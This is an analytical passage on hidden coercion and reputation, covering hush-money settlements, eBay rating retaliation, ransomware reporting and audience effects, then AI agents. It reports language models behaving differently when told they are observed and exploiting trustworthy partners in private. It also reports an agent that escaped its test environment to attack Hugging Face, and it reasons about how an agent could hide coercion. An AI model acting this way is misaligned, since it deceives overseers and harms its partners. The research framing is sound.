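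The other partners could easily pay the victim an extra 1 to talk, but the bargainer can outbid them. At δ = 0.9, it would lose 9 for each partner that left, or 441 in total, so it would pay up to 441 for the victim's silence.

Having to pay for the victim's silence can still deter the bargainer from coercion. If the victim could charge the full 441 that silence saves the bargainer, coercion would cost the bargainer as much as if everyone knew about it. The strength of the deterrent therefore depends largely on how much of that saving the victim can get.

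### Hush money

In 1988 Xerox paid about $4.75 million to two families who blamed discharges from a plant near Webster, New York, for illnesses that included a rare cancer. Xerox admitted no liability. The judge sealed the records and forbade the families and their lawyers to discuss the matter publicly. Daughety and Reinganum (1999), in *Hush money*, use the case to introduce a model of the value of such silence.

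In the model, a victim sues a company that may have harmed a second person, who does not yet suspect it. Suppose a trial would cost the company 100 in expected damages and legal fees, and a second suit would cost it another 100. The second victim is certain to learn of the company's role after a trial, but has a 50% chance of learning of it after an open settlement and a 10% chance after a sealed one. A trial would therefore cost the company 200 in total. The company will pay up to 150 for an open settlement, because it still expects to lose 50 to the second victim, and up to 190 for a sealed one. The extra 40 comes at the expense of the second victim, who is less likely to discover that they have a case.

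A company's first victim does not know whether there is a second, but can offer the company an open settlement at one price or a sealed settlement at a higher price. Only a company that expects another suit will pay extra for secrecy. If the company chooses secrecy, the first victim learns that someone else has been harmed, but has by then promised not to tell anyone.

Daughety and Reinganum find that the first victim always gains from the option of a sealed settlement and the second never does. The company sometimes loses, because the first victim can use the two prices to extract more from it. In those cases, allowing sealed settlements can even make the company more careful. These results assume that the victim makes take-it-or-leave-it demands and that the company's guilt in one case is only weak evidence of its guilt in the other.

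In *Informational externalities in settlement bargaining* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2002), the company is equally culpable in both cases. Confidentiality then hurts victims and benefits the company on average, even though the victims make the settlement demands. In equilibrium, companies with a wide range of culpability pay for secrecy, so an outsider who hears of a sealed settlement cannot conclude that the company is among the most culpable.

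Conoco, an oil company, settled with 178 residents of two North Carolina trailer parks who accused it of leaking petrol into their drinking water. A clerk mistakenly gave a reporter the sealed settlement, and a local newspaper published the main details. The court held the reporter and the newspaper in contempt and based the civil penalty on how much more future suits were likely to cost Conoco, which then faced more than fifty similar claims. An appeal court later reversed the contempt findings on procedural grounds.

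Nobody has systematic data on confidential settlements, since court files often show only that the victim dropped the case. In theory, secrecy can also hurt the company. In *Secrecy and Safety* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2003), a firm that settles confidentially makes products that are less safe than those of a firm committed to openness, and customers who understand this may buy less.

### Retaliation on eBay

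Until 2007, buyers and sellers on the auction site eBay rated each other openly, so a seller could wait for the buyer's rating and respond in kind. Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2012), in *Engineering Trust*, found that when both sides left a neutral, negative or later withdrawn rating, the seller had rated second more than 85% of the time. Sellers who gave a negative rating typically did so within a day if the buyer's rating was negative, but took about three days if it was positive.

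In samples from the United States and Germany, more than 98% of buyers' ratings were positive. Yet Dellarocas and Wood, who studied the transactions that buyers left unrated, estimated that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied about 21% of the time. Retaliation was rare, at less than 1.2% of mutual ratings, but fear of it seems to have kept many buyers quiet.

Goodrich and Kerschbaum (2011), in *Privacy-Enhanced Reputation-Feedback Methods to Reduce Feedback Extortion in Online Auctions*, model an unhappy buyer's choice between false praise and an honest complaint. In their numerical example, a good rating is worth 5 to a trader, a bad one is worth −5, and reporting honestly brings satisfaction worth 3. A buyer who posts false praise and gets praise in return ends up with 5. A buyer who complains honestly ends up with 8 if the seller does not retaliate and −2 if the seller does. The buyer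 therefore does better by complaining honestly only if the chance of retaliation is below 30%. In data that Bolton and colleagues collected in 2007, sellers answered about 47% of the harshest complaints with a negative rating.

Bolton and colleagues tested two remedies on 192 students in Cologne who traded in a simulated market. One was blind feedback, which hides each rating until both sides can no longer react. The other kept the open ratings but added a detailed rating that only buyers could give and that sellers could not answer. Compared with open ratings alone, adding the detailed ratings raised the value created by trade by 27%. Blind feedback raised it by 16%, which could have been chance, and under that system sellers left feedback 34% of the time instead of about 60%.

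eBay introduced detailed ratings in spring 2007 and showed sellers only the averages. When a buyer gave the lowest detailed rating but a positive open one, the seller retaliated just 0.4% of the time. About 15% of the buyers who gave the lowest detailed rating hid it behind open praise in this way. In 2008 eBay went further and stopped sellers from giving buyers negative ratings at all. As Goodrich and Kerschbaum point out, this made ratings of buyers useless, and buyers could still threaten sellers.

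### Ransomware victims

In a ransomware attack, criminals lock or steal an organisation's data and demand payment. The victim may pay to stop the attackers publishing what they have stolen. Having paid to avoid publicity, it has little reason to announce the payment, which might also invite another attack. The British government says in the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026) that significant cases may go unreported each year, but gives no figure. It received just over 300 voluntary reports in the past year.

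Since 30 May 2025, Australia has required businesses with a turnover of at least A$3 million and operators of critical infrastructure to report any ransom they pay. According to the law firm MinterEllison, they have 72 hours from paying or learning of the payment, and there is no minimum amount. iTnews' *Australia's big end of town is paying ransomware groups* (2026) gives a total of 94 payments for the first eight months, 19 of them by critical infrastructure operators. This total leaves out smaller businesses and any larger ones that ignored the rule. It also leaves out victims who refused to pay, because the duty arises only on payment, according to guidance from the Department of Home Affairs.

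The maximum fine for not reporting a payment is A$19,800. If the authorities caught one in ten companies that failed to report, the expected fine would be about A$2,000, which is small for a large company worried about its reputation. The Australian Signals Directorate, the intelligence agency that receives the reports, does not check compliance, according to a Department of Home Affairs factsheet. The department moved from education towards enforcement in January 2026, and expects the number of reported payments to rise as businesses become more familiar with the rule.

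The United Kingdom announced its plan on 3 December 2026, but Parliament has not yet passed it. Medium and large organisations would have to report an attack within 72 hours of discovering it and again after 28 days. *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials had earlier wanted all victims to report attacks and get permission before paying. Public bodies and critical infrastructure operators would not be allowed to pay at all. The ban is meant to deter attackers by making payment impossible, but the government will not publish a full list of the operators it covers, so attackers may not know who cannot pay. A victim that broke the ban would also have a new reason to hide the attack.

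A 2022 US law will require critical infrastructure operators to report serious incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 (SC Media, *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September*, 2026). The law needs a detailed rule to take effect, and the responsible agency missed its legal deadline for writing one. It sent a final version to the White House on 1 October 2026 (Paubox, *The CIRCIA final rule is at the White House*, 2026). The rule was still awaiting review on 10 November (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026).

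Fines give victims a reason to report, and confidentiality makes reporting less damaging for them. But confidential reports mainly help the authorities and do not give the next victim a record of how a particular gang behaved.

### What a gap in the record means

A bargainer that coerces its partners may also control what others see. Suppose its partners rate it from 0 to 10, with every rating equally likely, and it can hide any rating. If readers treat a missing rating as a 5, the bargainer will show every rating above 5 and hide the rest. The hidden ratings then average 2.5, so readers should treat a missing rating as a 2.5. But then the bargainer gains by also showing its 3s, 4s and 5s. By repeating this reasoning, readers come to treat any missing rating as a 0, and the bargainer gains nothing by hiding one. Economists call this unravelling and trace it to work by Grossman and by Milgrom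 in 1981.

Pei (2024) notes in *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* that the argument fails when readers do not know what evidence exists. A bargainer that shows nine perfect ratings may have had nine dealings, or twelve, three of which ended in coercion. Sealed settlements can create the same problem. Daughety and Reinganum quote a Texas judge who wrote, "Even the sealing orders are frequently sealed."

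### Players who can erase their past

Pei studies cooperation when players can edit their own records. Members of two large populations meet in random pairs each round. Each player's action produces a signal, which the player can freely erase. Later partners see the remaining signals, but not their exact dates or how many rounds the player has played. A fixed share of players leaves after each round, and newcomers replace them. Pei proves that if players live long enough, they almost always defect in every equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma. This is true even if they cannot invent good signals.

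A player who can erase the latest signal can always keep its present standing. Partners therefore cannot punish it for defecting and can only reward it for cooperating, by treating it better in future. That treatment can improve only up to a limit, and a player who has reached the limit has no further reason to cooperate. Among long-lived players, either the young seldom cooperate or most of the population has already reached the limit and stopped cooperating.

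The proof puts a number on this. If cooperating costs a player at least c* now, it must raise the player's average future payoff by at least c*(1−δ)/δ. That average cannot rise by more than R, the difference between the best and worst payoffs in the game. A player therefore cooperates, on average, no more than

(R/c*) × (δ/(1−δ))

times in its life. In the running example, payoffs range from −0.5 to 1.5 and defecting always gains 0.5, so R/c* = 4. Let δ be 0.9 times the chance of surviving to the next round. Players who live for 1,000 rounds on average can then cooperate at most about 36 times, or 3.6% of the time. The limit is 33% for an average life of 100 rounds and 0.4% for 10,000.

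Longer lives make cooperation rarer here, although in most repeated games they make it easier because players have more future payoffs to lose. This result holds provided that players' patience does not grow as fast as their lifespans. If players in the example valued next round's payoff at 0.99 of this round's instead of 0.9, the limit for 1,000 rounds would be 36%.

Players with lives of intermediate length can sustain some cooperation if g > l, meaning that a player gives up less by cooperating when the partner defects than when the partner cooperates. In Pei's construction, newcomers cooperate with senior players, who defect against everyone. If g ≤ l, nobody cooperates in any equilibrium that survives small private differences in payoffs. This condition is the opposite of the one for first-order records that players cannot edit, where cooperation required g < l.

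The theorem still holds if erasing a signal costs little, as when a restaurant offers a customer a gift card to remove a bad review, but it may not hold if the cost is large. A victim who can charge a high price for silence therefore protects later partners more than one who settles for a gift card, even though neither warns them.

### Holding reports and counting dealings

Blind feedback is a simple form of escrow, in which a third party holds a report until some condition is met. RentACoder, a market for programming work, switched to it in 2005. The correlation between the two sides' ratings fell from 0.62 to 0.21, which suggests that they traded fewer favours and threats, although average ratings barely changed. If the escrow releases a rating only when both sides have submitted one, a seller who expects a complaint can block it by not rating the buyer. A deadline solves this, but the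 seller can still cheat other buyers before it passes. Goodrich and Kerschbaum also propose computing scores from a random sample of ratings, so that a seller cannot work out who complained.

An escrow could instead hold a complaint until another victim of the same bargainer files one. In the earlier example, suppose two matching complaints raise the victim's benefit from 1 to 3, because they are harder to dismiss. The victim still pays 0.5 to file, but expects to lose 1.5 from retaliation and looking weak only if the complaint is released. If m is now the chance of a match, the victim files when

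m × (3 − 1.5) ≥ 0.5,

so a one-in-three chance is enough. However, if victims expect nobody else to file, they will not file either. The escrow also does nothing about a bargainer that coerces only one partner, and a bargainer can still pay its victims not to file.

The other remedy is to show how many dealings a player has had. Pei's theorem then no longer applies, because erasing a signal leaves a visible gap. Readers cannot treat every gap as coercion, since many satisfied partners never report. But if satisfied partners report 70% of the time, an honest bargainer with 100 dealings will have about 70 reports, give or take 5. A bargainer that coerced twenty partners and silenced them all would have about 56, which should arouse suspicion, while one that did this to only two would have about 69 and go unnoticed.

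Dellarocas and Wood drew this kind of inference from eBay's unrated transactions. It works only if someone other than the bargainer counts the transactions, such as a platform that handles the payments. The platform must also be able to recognise sham deals, because a bargainer could make up for missing reports by trading with friends who always leave good ones.

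## How people and language models act when observed and unobserved

A bargainer that buys silence or erases ratings can gain only if its partners treat it differently when they know what it did. It also has to notice who is watching and act on that, which the theory assumes players do. An audience effect is a change in behaviour caused by having an audience or believing there is one. Reputation segmentation predicts a specific kind, in which a player treats a partner better when people who could respond will learn of it, and ignores onlookers who can do nothing. Experiments on people, fish and language models have tested parts of this prediction, though mostly with generosity or cooperation rather than coercion.

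### People with a real audience

*Does observability affect prosociality?* (Bradley, Lawrence and Ferguson, 2018) combined 134 results from 117 papers, with 788,164 participants. Each study compared a control group with people who had an audience or some sign of one, and measured behaviour that helps others, such as giving money or blood. The average correlation between observability and helping was r = 0.141, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.106 to 0.175. If half of all participants helped and half had an audience, a correlation of 0.14 would mean that about 57% of those with an audience helped, compared with 43% of the rest.

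The effect varied so much between studies that the true effect in a new one could be anywhere from about −0.2 to almost 0.5. It was larger when participants' choices could influence how others later treated them in the experiment (0.248, against 0.119 when they could not) and when participants played repeatedly (0.269, against 0.106 for single games). A concern for reputation would produce both differences. However, when Bradley and colleagues analysed the significant factors together, only repetition still had a clear effect.

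People who only watched had a larger effect (0.352) than fellow participants (0.154), which the theory does not predict, since fellow participants were usually in a better position to reward or punish. Only 12 results involved such onlookers, and in one of those studies they stood directly behind the players. Bradley and colleagues suggest that close scrutiny may have an effect of its own, or that participants worried about meeting the onlookers later.

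Effects were weaker outside the laboratory (0.077) than inside it (0.170), but one field experiment found a large effect. Yoeli and colleagues (2013), in *Powering Up with Indirect Reciprocity in a Large-Scale Field Experiment*, worked with a Californian electricity company that wanted customers to let it turn down their air conditioning when demand threatened to cause blackouts. Volunteers signed up on sheets in a shared area, usually by the mailboxes. Some sheets asked for a name and unit number, and others for a code that neighbours could not link to anyone. Of 1,408 residents, 8.8% signed up where the sheets asked for names and 3.0% where they asked for codes. By comparison, the company's usual $25 reward raised participation by about 0.9 percentage points.

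Residents seem to have cared what their neighbours would think. Making names visible raised participation from 4.8% to 11.4% in apartment buildings, where neighbours often meet, but had no clear effect in row houses and individual homes. It raised participation from 2.4% to 9.9% among owners and hardly at all among renters, who move more often. The effect was smaller and not statistically significant when the company did not mention the public benefit in its letters. Owners and renters differ in other ways too, but the pattern remained when Yoeli and colleagues controlled for differences such as ethnicity, missed payments and past electricity use. More than nine in ten residents did not volunteer, even where their neighbours could see the list.

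Being observed improves people's conduct only if the observers disapprove of bad conduct. Yoeli and colleagues describe a laboratory game in which making contributions to a common fund visible led to high contributions in the United States but not in Romania, where students did not punish those who gave little.

Other experiments with real audiences found no effect on behaviour. In *No effect of ‘watching eyes’*, a study of 355 people, participants in a public condition felt more exposed than other participants but gave away no more money. *Green when seen?*, a registered report (a journal accepted the plan before the researchers collected data), found no support for an effect of being observed on environmental conservation in the laboratory. An audience therefore improves people's behaviour on average, but far less reliably than a model of calculating players would predict.

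### Pictures of eyes

A picture cannot report anyone's behaviour, so a player who cares only about consequences should ignore it. Haley and Fessler (2005), in *Nobody's watching?*, tested whether people do so using the dictator game, in which one person receives money and decides how much to give to another, who has no say. Almost twice as many people gave something when the computer displayed a stylised pair of eyes, although they were just as anonymous as the control group. A study the following year found that people at a university were more likely to pay for their milk when a picture by the honesty box showed a face rather than a plant.

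The usual explanation for people's response to pictures of eyes is that humans evolved in small groups, where anything that looked like eyes probably belonged to someone who mattered. Van Lange and Manesi (2023), in *Reputation Reminders*, describe this response as a misfire of the brain's system for detecting real observers. If so, people may behave well in front of an audience partly out of habit.

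Many attempts to repeat these results failed. Northover and colleagues (2017) pooled the experiments on generosity in two meta-analyses, one of how much people gave (26 experiments, 2,732 participants) and one of whether they gave anything (27 experiments, 19,512 participants). Neither found that images of watching eyes had a significant effect. Northover summarises both analyses in *Can Images of Watching Eyes Increase Generosity?*, an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology.

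Defenders of the idea reply that most of these experiments used the wrong setting. Nettle (2022) accepts in *Breaking cover on the watching eyes effect* that the effect is fragile in economic games, but argues that it may be real in everyday settings such as the coffee room, which the generosity analyses left out. Reviews that covered more kinds of behaviour were more favourable. Dear, Dutton and Fox (2019) found in *Do ‘watching eyes’ influence antisocial behavior?* that images of eyes reduced bad behaviour by 35% across 15 experiments. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) pooled 216 results from 91 articles in *How do eye cues affect behaviors?* and found a small but significant effect of about a tenth of a standard deviation.

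Van Lange and Manesi suggest that pictures of eyes work best when people see them briefly, are alone, feel less anonymous because of them and can easily do the right thing. These conditions are plausible, but almost every study found a different one. According to SPSP's article, one study found an effect only where few people were around, and another only where many were. Successful campaigns are also hard to interpret. A poster that cut bicycle thefts on a university campus by 62% combined a pair of eyes with a warning that thieves were under surveillance. Thieves could reasonably have believed the warning, so it may explain some or all of the drop.

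If images of eyes influence people, the effect is small and depends on the setting. It is therefore unlikely to explain most of people's response to real audiences, and reminding players that they may be observed is a poor substitute for letting others see what they do.

### People who pay to hide

The researchers decided who would see what in these experiments, but a bargainer that wants separate reputations may also make that choice itself, and some people will pay to keep others uninformed. Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006), in *What you don't know won't hurt me*, gave people $10 for a dictator game but let them leave with $9 instead. If they left, the other person got nothing and never learned that there had been a game. About a third took the $9, paying a dollar to keep the other person from knowing, even though they could have stayed, given nothing and kept the full $10. When the other person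 would not learn of the game either way, almost nobody paid to leave.

The recipients had no way to retaliate, so fear of losing future business does not explain the payments. People seem to dislike disappointing someone who knows what they could have done. This dislike can restrain a person even in a one-off encounter, but it can also lead people to avoid encounters where others would expect generosity.

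People also hide things they do at their own expense that may benefit the group. According to *Juvenile cleaner fish can socially learn the consequences of cheating*, bystanders in laboratory games reward those who help others more than those who punish cheats, and punishers pay to hide that they punished. Some players may therefore want privacy even though they have not exploited anyone.

### Cleaner fish

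Cleaner wrasse are small reef fish that eat parasites off larger fish, called clients. Cleaners would rather eat the client's protective mucus, but doing so harms the client and often makes it leave. Clients waiting nearby can see how a cleaner treats the current one, so cleaners face a choice much like the bargainer's.

Bshary and Grutter (2006), in *Image scoring and cooperation in a cleaner fish mutualism*, first tested whether clients use what they see. They let a client watch two cleaners through one-way mirrors. One was feeding from a model fish, apparently cleaning it, and the other was swimming about. In both trials, each with 14 clients, the clients spent significantly more than half their time near the cleaner that seemed to be cleaning.

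They then tested the cleaners, using plates in place of clients, fish flakes in place of parasites, and prawn, which cleaners prefer, in place of mucus. Each cleaner could feed from two plates. For twelve cleaners, the researchers removed both plates when the cleaner ate prawn from one, as if a waiting client had seen the bite and left. For the other twelve, they removed only the plate with the eaten prawn. Cleaners that stood to lose both plates ate only flakes from the first plate in a median of 7 trials out of 20, compared with 1.5 for the others.

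The cleaner fish learned this during the experiment and still got it wrong in most trials. Bshary and Grutter think fairly simple learning is enough to explain their behavior, because a wild cleaner serves clients more than 2,000 times a day and can learn which actions lead to more food. The University of Queensland's *One bite can destroy reputation* (2011) describes a later experiment in which cleaners cooperated more when real fish were watching, and those fish avoided cleaners that bit. These cleaners adjusted at once, but Scientific American's *Good cleaners* notes that they came from the wild and had probably learned to do so there.

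*Reputation management promotes strategic adjustment of service quality in cleaner wrasse* (Binning, Rey and colleagues, 2017) describes some cleaners that stroke small local clients with their fins, which attracts larger bystanders, and then bite the bystanders. The small clients are like the observed partners in the fifty-partner example, whom the bargainer treats well to keep the trust of the rest. The general tendency to serve clients better before an audience varies with where the cleaners live, and is typical of reefs with many cleaners and many kinds of client.

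Hiding cheating can fail if the victim or a punisher learns of it another way. Cleaner fish often work in pairs, and the larger male chases and bites a female whose cheating drives a client away. In *Cleaner fish are sensitive to what their partners can and cannot see*, McAuliffe, Drayton and colleagues (2021) put 12 males behind either a clear or an opaque partition while their female partners fed. Females ate 4.5 flakes on average before cheating by taking prawn when the male could see them, and 3.6 when he could not. The gap tended to be larger for females with more punitive partners. But the males punished early cheating whether or not they had seen it, perhaps because the females behaved differently afterwards.

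In a second experiment, females could choose to feed behind an opaque barrier or a clear one. At first they preferred the opaque barrier when the male was watching. But males punished them more for feeding there, and in later trials the females favoured the clear barrier. McAuliffe and colleagues call the effect fragile, and the females in the first experiment may have reacted to seeing the male rather than to what he could see. Even so, trial-and-error learning can produce different behaviour for different audiences, so an AI system would not need to reason about reputation to do the same.

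### Language models in public and private

*SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) directly tested how language models act when observed and unobserved. In each trial, a model played a single round of the prisoner's dilemma against a stranger. Each player got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 5 and the cooperator got 0. The model received a summary of the stranger's record, with a score from −5 to 5 and a short list of past moves, along with one of two notices. The public notice stated that future opponents would see the model's choice, and that cooperating would add 1 to its reputation and defecting would subtract 1. The private notice stated that the model's choice was anonymous and would leave no record.

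The test covered five small models (7 to 12 billion parameters) whose weights anyone can download. Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B are instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests without that step.

Reasoning models cooperated 11.6 percentage points more often in public than in private, and the difference was in the same direction at most levels of the stranger's score. The average effect in people was similar, at about 14 points in the illustration above. The gap for the two instruction-tuned models was 3.9 points, and at some scores they cooperated more in private. They made at most 1,000 choices under each notice, so chance alone would typically produce a gap of about two points, which makes the 3.9 points weak evidence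 of any effect.

In private, reasoning models sometimes defected more against strangers with a perfect score of 5 than against those with a score of 4. Jung and colleagues interpret this as exploiting highly trustworthy partners when doing so will not damage the model's own reputation. This would be the most direct sign of segmentation in the experiment, but the deviation is small and occurs at one end of the scale. The three models together faced each score in at most about 136 private trials, so chance could easily shift the difference in defection rates between two scores by five percentage points.

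The contrast between reasoning and instruction-tuned models is also uncertain, because groups of three and two models can differ in many ways besides reasoning. Jung and colleagues report that without any information about the stranger, reasoning models cooperated 60% of the time and instruction-tuned models 20%, but the set included only ten such trials.

A larger limitation is that the choices had no consequences, since each game lasted one round and the future opponents mentioned in the public notice never appeared. The experiment shows that a sentence about being observed can change a small model's choice, but not how a model would treat a series of real partners if it had to work out for itself which of them could talk to one another.

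### Debaters under observation

Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026), in *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, studied writing style rather than cooperation, using a much larger model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2. In each of 100 sessions, four copies of the model debated for ten rounds whether artificial intelligence has consciousness. The sessions differed only in a notice about who was observing. The researchers measured how much more varied the debaters' vocabulary became between the first and last rounds.

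| What the notice told the debaters | Average growth in variety |
|---|---|
| University researchers are monitoring and evaluating you | 24.9% |
| You are under monitoring and evaluation (no observer named) | 24.2% |
| An automated AI system is monitoring you, and no humans are | 22.2% |
| Nobody is monitoring you | 20.6% |
| Researchers are the intended audience but are not monitoring you | 17.7% |

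The notices made a difference overall, but after correction for multiple comparisons, only the gap between the highest and lowest figures was statistically significant. The difference between debaters monitored by researchers and debaters with no monitoring, which is the most relevant comparison here, was not significant. Neither was the difference between human and automated observers, although Covas and Hidalgo Toledo base part of their argument on it. Debaters monitored by researchers wrote messages about 3% longer than the others, which was a clear result.

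Covas and Hidalgo Toledo report that a second run of four conditions gave almost identical averages, matching the first run to one decimal place in three of them. With 20 sessions in each run, differences of about two points would be normal, so the match is surprisingly close and adds little confidence in the results.

Monitored debaters used more numbered lists and headings, but made the same arguments at about the same level. The study therefore suggests that telling a large model whether it is being observed can change how it presents itself, which is very different from treating one partner well and another badly.

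### Calculation, imitation or wording

The gap in the *SODE* experiment has at least three possible explanations. A model might calculate that a good reputation will benefit it later. It might imitate human writing, in which people often behave better when others are watching. Or it might respond to the wording of the notice, which attached "+1" to cooperation and so hinted that cooperation was the right answer.

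The calculation is easy to write down. If the stranger cooperates with probability p, defecting earns 1 + p more than cooperating, since it gains 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. In public, cooperating also leaves the model's reputation 2 points higher than defecting would. If each point of reputation is worth w in later games, cooperation pays when

2w > 1 + p.

The notice gave no value for w, so the models would have had to estimate it. Whatever the estimate, cooperation should have been least attractive with the strangers most likely to cooperate. But both kinds of model cooperated far more with strangers who had good scores. Such calculation therefore cannot be the whole explanation. The habit of returning kindness, which is common in human writing, fits the pattern better.

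Wording mattered in other parts of the experiment. Jung and colleagues also had the models play 30-round games against opponents that followed fixed rules, some generous and some exploitative. Qwen3-8B cooperated 53 points more with the generous opponents. In its written reasoning, it often compared the payoffs from a single round and ignored later rounds. The difference rose to 80 points when the researchers added a one-sentence reminder that the best move in one round may not give the highest total score. The same reminder made almost no difference to Llama. The reminder did not change the rules or payoffs, so Qwen3-8B was probably already able to consider later rounds but did not do so without a prompt.

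Changing the notice could distinguish between the three explanations. The table shows how much a model would cooperate under each explanation, compared with how much it cooperates when given the ordinary private notice.

| New notice | Calculation | Imitation | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later opponents see the choice, but there are no scores | More | More | About the same |
| Cooperating scores +1, but nobody ever sees the score | The same | The same | More |
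| Someone is watching, but there are no scores or later games | The same | More | About the same |
| Later opponents favour players who defect, and defecting scores +1 | Less | More | Less |

No single row distinguishes all three explanations, but the second and third together do. Researchers could also borrow two ideas from the debate study. Its notice that nobody was monitoring negated the notice about monitoring by researchers but used the same words, so a model that reacted only to the words should have behaved the same way under both. Researchers could also change only the observer named in the notice, as the study did with its automated observer. Another test of imitation would be to train one copy of a model on invented stories in which people behave better before an audience, train a second copy on stories in which they behave worse, and then have both play the same game.

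A stronger test of whether a model calculates would use real later games and vary the chance that others find out what it did. In the fifty-partner example, a one-in-nine chance of losing one outsider was enough to cancel the profit from coercing an unobserved partner for a gain of 10. If the gain is 12, the threshold rises to one in three. A model that calculates should change its behaviour near these thresholds, even if the researchers never mention reputation and let it learn from experience which partners talk to one another. There is no particular reason to expect that change from a model that imitates people or reacts to wording.

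All such experiments have to record behaviour that the subject is told is private. The private notice in *SODE* promised that the choice would leave no record, but the researchers recorded every choice. The small models may have taken the promise literally. A more capable model might suspect a test and behave as if in public under both notices, which would make the gap look smaller than it would be in ordinary use. Researchers who study people can at least keep the experimenter from knowing who chose what, though Bradley and colleagues found no significant difference between studies that did this and studies that did not. For language models, Covas and Hidalgo Toledo recommend comparing the same system's behaviour across different observation conditions, including ordinary use. That comparison requires records of what the system does when nothing in its instructions suggests a test.

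## Whether AI agents could keep separate reputations

Unlike the models in the *SODE* experiment, an AI agent that negotiates for a company usually gets no notice of who will see its choices. Suppose the bargainer with fifty partners is an AI agent, and so are its partners. The argument that it could coerce some of them and keep its good name with the rest has five premises:

1. The agent can tell which dealings others will learn of.
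2. Evidence does not leave the private dealing.
3. Outsiders infer nothing from gaps in the record or from the conduct of similar agents.
4. The identity that carries the record is narrow or replaceable.
5. Coercion pays even though nobody else sees it.

The argument can hold without all five at once. An agent doesn't need a new name if it can hide its conduct, and it has less need to hide if it can easily replace its name. In both cases, the agent must still gain from coercion.

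### Whose reputation is at stake

When a human trader cheats, it is fairly clear whom to distrust. An AI agent consists of a model and the software that runs it, and an operator deploys it for some purpose. A bad act could therefore damage at least four reputations.

| Reputation of | Dealings it covers | How to escape it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | Those under one name or account | Take a new name |
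| The model | Those of every agent running on it | Switch to another model |
| The operator | Those of every agent it deploys | Deploy agents that others cannot trace to it |
| The developer | Those of every model it has trained | Hardly possible for a well-known company |

*Acting with AI* (2026), a legal analysis, discusses an agent that allegedly responded to criticism by publishing a personal attack without human review. The operator's liability depends on how much autonomy the operator knowingly gave the agent and whether they ignored warning signs. The developer or deployer may bear the main liability if the system could publish such material without any check.

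A reputation restrains an agent only if whoever would suffer from losing that reputation can control what the agent does. An operator has that control if it can change its agent's instructions, but another company using the same model does not.

### Knowing which dealings will stay private

An AI agent usually can't see whether its partner saves the conversation, who reads it later or what the platform records. It can also reveal which model it runs on without any sign that someone is watching. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) had 14 models shop on Amazon and look up answers on Wikipedia while a hidden script recorded clicks, scrolling and timing. From these traces, a classifier could usually identify the model. On a measure that counts both missed and false identifications, it scored above 70% for most models and 96% for the easiest, whereas guessing would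 score about 7%.

As in the opening example, uncertainty about who will hear can deter coercion. A copied transcript could reach the other 49 partners at once, and the agent would lose 441 if they all left. Coercing an unobserved partner for a gain of 10 yields a profit of only 1, which even a 1 in 441 chance of losing all the others would cancel. With a gain of 40, however, coercion would remain profitable until that risk reached about 7%.

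An agent with thousands of dealings might learn from experience which partners talk to one another, much as cleaner fish learn when biting a client will leave them worse off. A coercer could also use fingerprinting, which identifies the model behind an agent, to pick partners whose models rarely complain or retaliate. Lugoloobi and colleagues worry that a website could similarly recognise a visitor's model and pick an attack known to work on it. The premise that agents know what others will learn is therefore doubtful for a new agent, but more plausible for one that has long dealt with the same population.

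### Evidence split between two parties

An AI agent's conversations are easy to record in full, so evidence of coercion will often exist, but it is difficult to connect that evidence to whoever is responsible. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an OpenAI agent that escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face could see the attack, and OpenAI separately noticed unusual activity in its own test. It became clear whose agent was responsible only when the two investigations connected.

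Many agents send their requests to a model hosted by another company, the vendor. Someone harmed by an agent sees what it does but not which account is behind it. The vendor sees the account and the text that passes through the model, but not what the agent does in the world. Chocron and colleagues propose using a "canary" to link the agent's actions to the account. An authorised investigator puts a distinctive string, such as the reference code RMA-7T4Q19, into something the agent will read. The vendor finds the account by searching its logs from a narrow period for that string. If the agent's operator might filter out odd strings, the investigator can instead use features that the agent needs for its task, such as the topic and tone of a phone call.

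Canaries work only while the agent is still reading what the investigator writes, so they cannot trace a coercer that has already obtained its concession and left. They also require the vendor to cooperate and do not cover operators that run a model on their own machines.

A victim that knows who coerced it may still be unable to prove it. Transcripts are easy to fake, and the coercer can produce a different version. The vendor's log could help settle the dispute, but it is confidential. The rest of the record may be scattered. *Acting with AI* lists several sources for the agent that published the personal attack: configuration files, scheduled tasks, the operator's prompts, records of switches between models, and platform logs.

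Fewer victims might stay silent if operators instructed their agents to report every threat automatically. But an operator that has given in to a threat may want to hide that, for the same reasons as a company that has paid a ransom.

### What one instance reveals about another

Outsiders can learn something even if no evidence leaves the dealing, because many agents may run on the same model. If one of them coerces its partners, others may well do the same in a similar position. Agents that share a model resemble the global type in the bargaining model, where a player's concession in one dispute showed how that player would act in the other.

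There is good evidence that related models behave alike in some respects. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models from seven developers play 38 games. In the prisoner's dilemma, the four frontier models from Anthropic all cooperated between 69.0% and 71.5% of the time. A model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its size, generation or reasoning ability did. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that forecasting errors had a correlation of 0.68 between agents on the same model and 0.40 between agents on different ones. At 0.68, ten agents on one model provide about as much information as 1.4 independent forecasters. These correlations suggest how much one instance can reveal about the rest, although they concern errors of judgement rather than misconduct.

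The developer's name alone can mislead partners about how often an agent will cooperate. In Affonso's tests, cooperation rates for OpenAI's models ranged from 1.5% to 53.7%. An operator that replaced GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Nano would have seen its agent's rate fall from 50.3% to 1.5%. The rate for Google's models rose from 8.3% to 56.8% over four generations. An agent's reputation may therefore become outdated as soon as its operator upgrades the model.

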